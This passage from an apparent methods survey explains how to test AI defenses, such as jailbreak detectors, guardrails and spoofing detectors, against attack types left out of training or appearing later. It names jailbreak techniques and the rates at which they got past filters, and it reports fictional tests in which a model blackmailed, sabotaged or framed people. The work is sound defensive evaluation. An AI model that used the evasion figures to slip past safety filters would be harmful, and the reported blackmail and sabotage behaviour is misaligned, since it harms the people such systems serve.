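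Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defenses on CIFAR-10 using nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They divided each defense's accuracy by that of a classifier trained on the same attack, as in the original ImageNet-UA. The best defense averaged 67.8 out of 100 across all attacks. But when they scored each defense on the attack it handled worst, the highest score was 3.3, and every defense did worse than random guessing. The three defenses with the highest worst-attack scores ranked fourth to sixth on average score.

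Whether a team scores a defense by its average or its worst case can also change which checkpoint it should keep. In perceptual training, the average score generally rose during training, but the worst-case score fell because resistance to elastic warping got worse. A team that tuned for the average would train longer and weaken the defense where it was already weakest. Zimmer and Karame's 2025 experiments showed a similar conflict in the choice of learning rate.

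### Fake faces

A face recognition system needs a second detector to tell a live face from a photograph, a screen or a mask. Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues collected the SiW-M dataset to test such detectors on unfamiliar fakes (*Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, 2019). It contains 968 videos of 13 types of fake and 660 videos of 493 real people. In each of 13 rounds, they trained a detector on 12 types and 80% of the real videos, then tested it on the remaining type and the other 20% of the real videos. Nobody in the real test videos appeared in the real training videos.

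They set one threshold using training data and kept it for every round. A deployed detector has to work this way because its owner has no examples of the unknown fake to adjust the threshold with. The table gives results for their detector, which sorts faces into groups of similar fakes before judging whether each face is real.

| Type absent from training | Fakes missed | Real faces flagged |
|---|---|---|
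| Printed photograph | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Replayed video | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Half mask | 0.7% | 29.3% |
| Silicone mask | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| Transparent mask | 58.6% | 13.4% |
| Makeup that hides identity | 73.2% | 11.5% |
| Average of all 13 types | 17.1% | 16.6% |

Hardly any of the individual attack types have a miss rate close to the average. Transparent masks and identity-hiding makeup account for well over half of the total, and Liu and colleagues found that the detector represented both as unusually similar to real faces. A test limited to printed photographs and replayed videos, like those in earlier work on unknown fakes, would not have revealed these failures.

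Many papers on fake faces also report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it flags of real faces. Finding that threshold requires the test data, and the equal error rate may not show that a detector fails at a fixed threshold. When paper glasses were the held-out type, an older detector had an equal error rate of 18.6% and the new one 20.5%, so the older one looked slightly better. At the fixed threshold, the older detector missed 72.2% of the fakes and the new one missed 17.0%.

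But the fixed threshold doesn't make the comparison fair either. Liu and colleagues used the same threshold, 0.2, for both detectors, although the two sets of scores may not be comparable. On average, the older detector flagged 8.9% of real faces and the new one flagged 16.6%, so the new one caught more fakes partly because it flagged all faces more readily. The average of the two kinds of error was 23.6% for the older detector and 16.8% for the new one, but their average equal error rates were much closer, at 17.0% and 16.1%. A better comparison would hold both detectors to the same false positive rate.

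Liu and colleagues also used one of the 13 types, a partial disguise called Funny Eye, to make design choices. They compared four ways of combining the detector's two outputs and kept the one with the lowest error on Funny Eye. They also used Funny Eye to compare other parts of the design, then included it in the final results. Without it, the new detector's lead in average error shrinks from 6.8 points to 4.9.

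### Fake voices

Researchers who study fake speech usually hold out several attack types at once. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting synthetic, converted and replayed speech. In the part of the 2019 challenge on synthetic and converted speech, the training and development recordings came from the same six attack algorithms. The evaluation recordings came from 13 algorithms, 11 of which were not used in the training or development sets.

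This design keeps the new attacks out of training and tuning, but the development set has no unfamiliar attacks to guide the choice of detector. Holding out the six known algorithms in turn during training, as in the inner loop of nested selection, would provide unfamiliar attacks for that choice.

The 2019 challenge also didn't require teams to set a threshold using the development data. Its main measures were the equal error rate and the lowest value of a cost function over all possible thresholds, both calculated from evaluation scores. They show how well a detector separates real speech from fake speech, but a deployed detector with a threshold chosen using older attacks could do much worse.

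### When everyone knows the unseen attacks

Liu and colleagues distinguish in a footnote between unseen attacks, which designers know about but leave out of training, and unknown attacks, which designers have never heard of, but then treat the two as the same. A published list of test attacks can only provide unseen attacks. Once SiW-M was public, any designer could think about transparent masks while building a detector, even without training on any.

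Some benchmark rules address this better than others. Kang and colleagues advised developers not to train on ImageNet-UA's six test attacks, but a developer could follow that advice and still publish whichever of 50 configurations scored best on them. *MultiRobustBench* defines unforeseen attacks more strictly, so a developer who uses an attack to train a model, or to choose between models or checkpoints, can't call that attack unforeseen. But leaderboard organizers can't check what developers tried before they submitted a defense.

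A field can also overfit to a list of attack types without any single team doing so. Suppose that 100 papers each publish one defense, all equally good, and test it on the same eight attack types with 500 pictures per type. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, the top score would be about 9 points too high, even if every team tested only once. Later researchers who build on the winner would inherit a design that partly reflects those eight types.

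Researchers could use the revised ImageNet-UA to measure whether defenses have been fitted to the old list of attacks. Four of its eight test attacks (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor) date from the 2019 version, and four were new in 2023. If so, defenses developed against the old list between those years should do worse on the new four, relative to the old four, than older defenses do. The main results can't settle the question because most of the classifiers tested are general-purpose image models or standard baselines.

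ImageNet-UA, MultiRobustBench and SiW-M all make their attack types public. So does RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to evaluate more than 120 image classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) recognize that new defenses may adapt to AutoAttack, and they invite outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defense. That adds attacks the developers couldn't have tuned on, but only for the defenses someone chooses to attack.

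ASVspoof came closer to keeping its attacks secret. In 2019, the organizers withheld the labels of the evaluation recordings while teams were competing and published them afterwards. The original entrants couldn't tune directly on the evaluation attacks, but anyone who has used the dataset since has been able to check each configuration of their defense against all 13.

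## Holding out attack types from language-model defenses

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the size limit on image attacks. The attacker may replace every word of a prompt, translate it or spread it over ten messages, as long as the model ends up doing what the attacker wants. This makes a low score on an unfamiliar technique harder to interpret. ImageNet-UA compares each defense with classifiers trained on the same attack at the same strength. A team working with prompts can only approximate this comparison, by training an extra detector on data that includes the held-out technique and checking how much better it does.

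A model can also score well because an attack is too difficult for it to understand, even if its defense is weak. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) left two kinds of encoded prompt out of its tests because the models generally couldn't decode them and replied with nonsense. Counting those replies as successful defenses would have made every model look safer.

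The base model may already have been trained on published attacks, so a "new" technique is usually one that is absent from the defense's own training and tuning.

Finally, a team has to decide whether to hold out the harmful request, the technique wrapped around it, or both.

### Holding out requests and techniques separately

Suppose the invented team builds each of its eight families by applying one technique to the same 500 harmful requests. The team holds out encoding as the new technique and 100 requests as the new requests. That leaves 400 requests combined with seven techniques, or 2,800 prompts. The team sets aside 400 of these at random for testing and trains on the other 2,400. The table shows the four groups of test prompts, with invented detection rates.

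| Test prompts | Number | Detection rate | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen requests, seen techniques | 400 | 96% | The detector catches new combinations of familiar parts |
| New requests, seen techniques | 700 | 94% | It catches known techniques when attackers ask for something else |
| Seen requests, new technique | 400 | 71% | It catches familiar requests in an unfamiliar disguise |
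| New requests, new technique | 100 | 58% | It catches a new kind of jailbreak used for a new purpose |

New requests alone lower the detection rate by 2 points, and the new technique alone lowers it by 25. If the two effects added up, the detector would catch 69% of the last group. It caught only 58%, which suggests that it caught some encoded prompts only because the requests in them were not new. But the margin of error for 100 prompts is about 10 points either way, so this evidence is weak.

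The team can get a better estimate by repeating the process for every combination of the eight techniques and five groups of 100 requests. After these 40 rounds, each prompt has been tested once with both its technique and its request held out. This reduces the error from having few prompts, but the team still has only eight techniques.

Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, usually changes the requests, the techniques and the writing style together, so researchers can't tell from a drop in the score which change caused it.

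### Three early designs

Three projects from 2024 separated training attacks from test attacks in different ways. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any text that a tool returns. They deliberately left some kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, out of this training. They reported that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and up to 34% on the excluded kinds. The excluded attacks were probably not new to GPT-3.5, though, because its earlier training may have included public jailbreaks and had already taught it to refuse many harmful requests.

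*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors that holds out requests by reserving 100 behaviors for tuning and 410 for testing. It also introduces R2D2, a model adversarially trained against a single attack, GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Testing R2D2 with other attacks therefore holds out techniques as well.

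In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defense can adapt after its developers see a few examples of a new jailbreak. A language model wrote similar examples, and the best method trained an input classifier on them. With one observed example per technique, the classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar variants. Those variants came from techniques already represented in the classifier's training examples, so the 15-fold figure measures resistance to modified attacks, not new families.

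### How earlier defenses did on other attacks

Yang and colleagues later tested R2D2 and a defense called RR on 26 kinds of attack. RR trains a model to disrupt its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Their own method, SCoT, trains a model to describe the purpose of a request and check it against a list of harmful categories before answering. The table gives attack success rates for models based on Mistral-7B, a small language model.

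| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | RR | SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no technique | 45% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 89% | 8% | 11% | 38% |
| Instruction to begin by agreeing | 92% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 70% | 60% | 23% | 0% |
| Role-play | 72% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| Letters replaced with similar symbols | 45% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Translation into Malayalam | 55% | 19% | 43% | 0% |

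As with image classifiers, how much a defense helps against an attack left out of tuning depends on the attack. R2D2's resistance to GCG carried over to a direct instruction to begin by agreeing, which has a similar aim, but much less to role-play and PAIR. RR blocked every plain harmful request but did little against requests that used symbols or Malayalam.

The columns aren't perfectly comparable. Yang and colleagues took the GCG and PAIR figures for the first three models from an earlier paper. R2D2 also had different chat training from the original model in the table, so adversarial training isn't the only cause of the differences between those two columns.

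Not all of the attacks used to test SCoT were new to it either. Its training data included harmful requests that a language model had rewritten in slang, in unusual dialects and with several kinds of persuasion, following examples from a benchmark called SorryBench. Many of the test attacks, including role-play, also came from SorryBench. But Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the rewritten requests, and attacks from SorryBench still succeeded at most 5% of the time on the Mistral model. This is better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar phrasing than the main result is. GCG succeeded 50% of the time against the version trained without the rewritten requests.

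Another of their experiments shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough. When they removed the harmless examples from SCoT's training data, almost every attack failed, but the model also scored zero on mathematics and general knowledge tests. They attribute this to severe overfitting to refusals.

### New requests, familiar techniques

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) kept test data out of model selection. They trained small classifiers to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, using data from 14 collections of prompts and 16 target models. Several models had answered each question, so they kept all answers to a question on the same side of every split. They chose classifiers and thresholds on validation data, and only then tested them on two outside benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate.

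The outside test used the same four techniques as training: a single prompt, a request split into harmless-looking parts, gradual escalation, and a misleading context. It therefore belongs in the second row of the invented team's table. Some requests may not have been new either, because some of JailbreakBench's behaviors come from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were both in the training data.

The smaller classifier missed 42.2% of the harmful examples, and the larger one missed 14.6% but raised many more false alarms. These rates are hard to interpret because the labels don't match their description. Jeon and colleagues say that the labels describe the original prompts, not the models' answers. If so, at least 7% of the 1,400 test prompts should be labeled harmful, since the harmful half of JailbreakBench alone makes up that share. But their precision and recall figures imply that only 4%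 to 5% were. The order in which they opened the data is still a good model for other teams.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a defense for future attack techniques by training an attacker alongside it. They used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks and gave them to the attacker, a second language model. The attacker learned from its failures against an RR model, and the RR model then learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. They ran two rounds of this.

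They tested each version of the defense against three groups of attacks. "Seen" attacks came from the published papers. "Unseen" attacks came from the trained attacker, which had eight tries at each of 100 new requests. The last group came from outside the process. The table shows attack success rates for one seen attack, the unseen attacks and one outside attack.

| Test | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
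|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, a published attack used in the process | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The trained attacker, new requests | 73% | 4% | 7% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, from outside the process | 100% | 96% | 38% |

The attacks that Wang and colleagues call unseen came from the same attacker whose successful attacks supplied the training data. The attacker could invent new strategies, but the test still mostly covers new requests made with related techniques. After the first round, the defense stopped nearly all of these attacks but almost none from the Simple Adaptive Attack.

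The second round helped much more against the outside attack, so the process may produce some general resistance. The other four outside attacks add little evidence for this, because three never worked even before training and the fourth worked only 3.75% of the time. The 100% starting figure may also overstate the harm, because it comes from a rule-based check, whereas a language-model judge classed most of the attacks on the RR model as unsuccessful.

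### Detectors trained without attacks

If a defense is trained on no jailbreaks, every jailbreak technique in the test is new to it. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, which covers models that read both images and text. They first trained a small classifier for each layer of the model, using 100 harmless inputs and 100 plainly harmful ones. Each classifier uses its layer's activity to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, so each input gets one probability per layer.

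They then trained a second network on harmless inputs only. This network compresses each list and then tries to reconstruct it. Lists that resemble those from harmless inputs are easy to reconstruct, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

The detector had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attacks and three target models. Tuning probably didn't add much. The main setting controls which layers the detector uses, and the average AUC stayed above 0.999 at all five values that Liang and colleagues tried. The test requests also came from a different collection than the training requests, so both the attack and the request in each jailbreak were new to the detector.

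The results were worse when Liang and colleagues changed the harmless test inputs. With questions from the MM-Vet2 benchmark, average AUCs fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest for any attack was 0.891. The drop matters more at a fixed threshold. For one target model, they recommend flagging inputs with a reconstruction error above 0.075, but the harmless MM-Vet2 questions averaged 0.107, so a deployed detector would probably flag many of them. Avoiding attack data removes the dependence on known attacks, but the detector still depends on its examples of harmless inputs. They also didn't test attackers who try to imitate the internal activity that harmless inputs produce.

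### Were the attacks new to the filters?

The evidence so far suggests that defenses often do worse on unfamiliar techniques. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tested ten published jailbreaks against six filters that check prompts, answers or both, and concluded that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried.

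One filter, PromptGuard, makes that standard too easy to meet, because it flagged every harmless prompt in the test. The result for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, is much stronger evidence. No more than 9% of attempts got past it for any combination of attack and target model, and it flagged 14% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, each covering a topic similar to that of a harmful prompt. Other filters were less consistent, with up to 48% of attempts getting past Llama Guard and up to 81% past OpenAI's moderation service.

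The attacks were probably not new to o3. All ten were public by the end of 2024, OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and most of the harmful requests came from well-known benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't separate attacks that were in a filter's training data from those that weren't, so it is good evidence that filters stop published jailbreaks but weak evidence about new ones.

Llama Guard's results hint at how a filter might handle new attacks. Xin and colleagues cite the 2023 version, and if they tested that version, it predates several of the attacks. It flagged at least 90% of prompts from Adaptive, a 2024 attack that leaves the harmful request readable, but only 35% to 56% of prompts from CodeChameleon, another 2024 attack, which hides the request in a coding task. A filter may not need training on a technique if it can still recognize the request.

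Attackers can also adapt a familiar technique to the filter. Xin and colleagues ran an automated attack called TAP against a model protected by OpenAI's moderation service, and 28.4% of attempts succeeded. When they let TAP keep revising a prompt until its result also passed the filter, 88.3% succeeded. The technique was the same in both tests, so holding it out of the filter's training wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

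### Training a model's own behavior

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave well in situations with no attacker. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI system can pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios on average. The researchers then trained it further on several datasets and measured the rate again.

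| Added training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

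In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, while in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and can act by using tools. Although the advice data is therefore much less like the test, it worked as well as a dataset of test-like scenarios 28 times its size.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated audit of a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios had nearly eliminated misbehavior on the original test but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. A developer who looked only at the original test would have rated the two approaches about equally.

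Besides being different from the test, the advice data had the advantage that Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that revision, training on advice left the misbehavior rate at 19%, far higher than with the best test-like data. Training data unlike the test therefore isn't enough by itself, and the quality of the responses may also explain part of the advice data's advantage on the audit.

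The low rates on the original test may also be somewhat optimistic, because Kutasov and colleagues tried eight different instructions for improving the responses to test-like scenarios and compared the resulting models on the same three kinds of test. This is tuning, even though the training data didn't contain the test scenarios. The audit is a better held-out test, provided they didn't also use it to choose the datasets.

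Other training that didn't resemble the test also improved behavior on it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

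Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

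## Splitting by time

A temporal split shows how a defense would have performed if its developers had released it on a certain date and not updated it since, while leaving out an attack family shows how it handles attacks they chose to ignore.

### The procedure

Suppose the invented team's attacks and harmless prompts carry dates from January to December. The team could proceed as follows.

1. Sort all the data by date and remove items with missing or impossible dates.
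2. Fix the periods before running any experiment. Here, January to June is for training, July and August are for tuning, and September to December is for testing.
3. Train all 40 configurations on the data from January to June.
4. Set each threshold on harmless prompts from July and August, and choose the configuration with the highest detection rate on attacks from those months.
5. Retrain that configuration on January to August, holding back some recent harmless prompts to set its threshold again.
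6. Score it separately on each month from September to December, giving the detection rate and the false positive rate. Change nothing between months.

The tuning window follows the training period because the team wants a configuration that does well on later attacks. Tuning on a random fifth of the data from January to August would favor configurations that do well on attacks from the training months.

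Once the team has seen results, it must not move the cut, the date on which the test begins. If a new kind of attack appears in September and the detector misses it, moving the cut to October would put that attack into the training data and drop the worst month from the test. A team that tries four cuts and publishes the best result has tuned on the test. *PIDS-Bench* froze every split and published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. The same safeguard would also work here.

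A single cutoff date tests only one stretch of history. The team can use several cutoff dates, provided it fixes them all in advance and reports every result.

### TESSERACT's three constraints

Malware researchers worked out much of this method. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test of a malware detector:

- Every item in the training data is older than every item in the test data.
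- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items come from the same dates.
- The share of harmful items in the test matches the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The first condition matters because malware comes in families of closely related samples. Random folds will probably put at least one sample from every family in the training set, but a deployed detector has to detect families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

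Breaking the second condition gives the detector a shortcut. If the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for Android functions introduced between those years. Mixing jailbreaks from 2023 with harmless chats from 2026 would create similar clues. The harmless prompts also need to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold set on tidier prompts can cause too many false alarms.

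The third condition matters for any score that depends on the mix of items, such as F1. A detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malware and 0.95 if 90% were. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a detector called MaMaDroid with the dates in the right order. Its F1 was 0.32 when 10% of the training and test apps were malware. When 90% were, its F1 was 0.96, about what it would have scored by flagging every app.

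Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version under the same title. The original study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, and the extended one used 259,230 from 2014 to 2018. The last row of the table gives results for detectors trained on apps from 2014 and tested on all the later ones. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. All scores are F1, with malware making up 10% of the apps.

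| Experiment | Drebin, three years | MaMaDroid, three years | Drebin, five years | DeepDrebin, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Some test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three conditions met | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Random folds gave the highest score in every column. Mismatched periods raised both scores in the original study but lowered Drebin's in the extended one. Breaking the second condition therefore makes a score unreliable but does not always inflate it.

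Splitting by time can also separate methods that look similar. In the original study, Drebin's lead over MaMaDroid grew from 0.08 to 0.26. In the extended study, Drebin's lead over DeepDrebin seems to grow from 0.01 to 0.11, but this is doubtful. Kan and colleagues also report each detector's error counts over the four test years. For what appears to be the same experiment, those counts imply an F1 of about 0.45 for DeepDrebin, close to Drebin's 0.47.

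Part of the drop on the five-year data may come from having less training data, since the time split trains on about 58,000 apps and random folds train on about 233,000. The test also runs for four years without updating the detector, which is much longer than most developers would wait.

### Area under time

A single score for the whole test period hides how quickly a defense declines. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced the area under time, or AUT:

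AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

P(k) is the score, such as F1 or the detection rate, in test period k, and N is the number of periods. AUT is the average height of the line that joins the scores on a graph. If a detector catches 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% of attacks in four successive months, its AUT is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3 = 0.70. The first and last months count half as much as the others, and the number of attacks in a month doesn't affect its weight.

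A detector that caught 70% every month would have the same AUT, but it would be worse for the first two months and better after that. Developers should therefore publish the monthly scores as well. For example, in Kan and colleagues' results, Drebin's AUT for F1 over all 48 test months was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49, but the yearly figures differ.

| Year after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
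|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the original study, deep learning seemed to hold up better over time, but that advantage disappeared with two more years of data. In the first three months, the AUTs were 0.75 and 0.72, already about 0.1 below the scores from random folds. Most of the decline came later, as the detectors aged.

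Kan and colleagues also found that tuning on the months just before the cut helped over the next two years but little or not at all over four. They used the last four months of 2014 to choose the share of malware in the training data, then retrained on the whole year with that share. This raised Drebin's AUT from 0.61 to 0.64 over two years, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 over four. When they tuned Drebin for precision (the share of flags that are correct), tuning raised precision from 0.85 to 0.87 over two years but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.72 over four.

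Other kinds of malware changed less. A detector of malicious Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and a detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, though over only ten weeks. A team needs dated prompts to test whether prompts behave like Android apps, like PDF files, or like neither.

### Which date counts

One attack can have several dates. Suppose someone first uses a jailbreak in March, a researcher publishes it in June, and a dataset's creators collect it in September. If the data is split by collection date at the end of August, the jailbreak counts as a future attack, even though it had been public since June.

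The team should train only on attacks it had already collected by the cut, and should count an attack as new only if its earliest known use or publication came after the cut. The jailbreak in this example meets neither condition. It can stay in the test as an old attack that the team had missed.

*BrowseSafe++* records when a deployed browser agent encountered each of its real injections. To track changes over time, its developers count identical texts once, at the earliest date. They leave out injections from an older benchmark because they could only estimate those dates from similar attacks. Kan and colleagues used a date stored with each Android app. For about 25,000 apps, they compared this date with the date VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, first recorded the app. The two dates always matched.

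Labels also change over time. Antivirus programs sometimes reclassify an app as malware months after it appears, and their verdicts take about a year to settle. A strict test would train on the labels that existed at the cutoff date, because later corrections were not available then.

The cut also has to apply to the base model, whose training data may include attacks from the test period. The team can use an older base model or move the cut past the end of the base model's training data, as long as it does so before seeing any results.

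### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split jailbreak data by time. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week on all the data so far. In one version, people supplied the correct labels. In the other, they treated the detector's own labels for each week's prompts as correct.

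| Detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter rate, retraining the detector on its own labels cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% without any human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly, so that each week's were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly.

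The method was less reliable when the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels then gave a detection rate of 97.5% at 1% false positives, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Retraining less often lowered the rate further, to 96.7% for monthly updates and 96.3% for updates every two months.

The dataset also makes the task easier than it sounds. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day, favoring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. The average template therefore appears about 39 times, and one that stayed popular from March to December would repeatedly count as a later attack. Much of the change over time is in which templates were popular.

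The detector's base model, Llama-3.2-3B, came out in 2024, after every attack in the test, so it may have learned about some of these public jailbreaks before Piet and colleagues trained it. If so, a detector built in early 2023 would have gotten worse faster. They also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, and they exclude multi-turn conversations. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse even when nobody targets it, but its small miss rates are a poor guide to 2026, when models and attacks are very different.

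*BrowseSafe++* provides much newer dated attacks. Its developers traced 30,552 distinct injections from real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and classified each by attack type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these three attributes by the end of 2025, and 133 more appeared in 2026. Role manipulation, one of the 24 attack types, grew from 21.4% of the injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

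The developers point out that these dates allow testing on attacks from after a chosen cutoff date, but they don't report such a test. A team could train on the 15,073 injections from 2025 and score each quarter of 2026 separately. This test would be far more current than JailbreaksOverTime and would use attacks that people had placed on real pages.

### What a time split mixes together

Attacks from after the cut include both new families and old ones that are still in use. Suppose 70% of the later attacks belong to old families and 30% to new ones, and the invented team's detector catches 96% of the attacks from old families and 55% of those from new families. Its overall detection rate is 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 55% = 83.7%.

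A very different detector could have the same score.

| Detector | Old families | New families | Overall, 30% new | Overall, 50% new | Overall, 10% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 55% | 83.7% | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| B | 84% | 83% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.9% |

The overall rate for detector A can move by 16 points just because attackers use more or fewer new methods, even if the detector stays the same. Someone who saw only the 83.7% couldn't predict this or tell what to fix, because detector B needs more work on attacks it has already seen and detector A needs to generalize better.

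The team should therefore publish both rates along with the share of later attacks that were new. That share is useful in itself, and leave-one-family-out evaluation can't measure it. The team should also list the new families. If only two appeared after the cut, a rate of 55% might be the average of 95% and 15%, and it would be a poor guide to the rate for a third family.

Deciding which attacks are new requires the same grouping rules as any other held-out test. A new combination in *BrowseSafe++* may be a familiar trick in a different part of the page, so the 133 combinations from 2026 can't be counted as 133 new families. JailbreaksOverTime doesn't separate templates from before and after the first month, so it's hard to say how much of the 5.5% miss rate came from new templates.

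### Whether fast updates are enough

If most attacks are old and developers can fix the rest within a day, resistance to unseen families might not matter much. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for guardrails that keep learning after release. In its preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of requests disguised with three unfamiliar methods. One fixed model may be unable to anticipate every disguise, and Rapid Response had already shown that a single example of a new jailbreak can greatly improve a filter.

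Updating a detector can also require few labels. Each month, Kan and colleagues labeled only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions, or about 42 apps. This raised Drebin's AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.63 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.65. Labeling all 201,490 test apps raised them to 0.79 and 0.82, so 1% of the labels produced nearly half of the gain.

The strongest case for fast updating comes from a guardrail in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes an automated system at Sangfor, a security company. After staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains and tests the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack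 in a language with little training data.

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guardrail on six of these threats, including those that version had not yet been trained on. Most studies of updating leave out the comparison this allows. The scores are F1, in percent.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guardrail | Last version before the threat's update | After the threat's update |
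|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update nearly solved the problem it targeted, but earlier updates had raised the score on a later threat by only 3 to 11 points. After five updates, the guardrail scored only 68.7 on the sixth threat.

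The last column may be slightly too high, because the system gives a guardrail extra training if it scores below 95 on the new threat, and the published scores seem to be the same ones used for that decision. But the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on separate versions of the three disguises that Ming and colleagues built from published attacks. The middle columns are probably lower than they would be for a typical new threat, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the guardrail. Three of the six are also new kinds of content that nobody had trained the guardrail to flag, so it would have needed an update for those however robust it was in general.

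Fast updating works less well when a new attack is very different from earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested their self-updating detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were not in their dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A detector retrained on its own labels would treat most of these attacks as harmless examples, so the update could make the detector worse.

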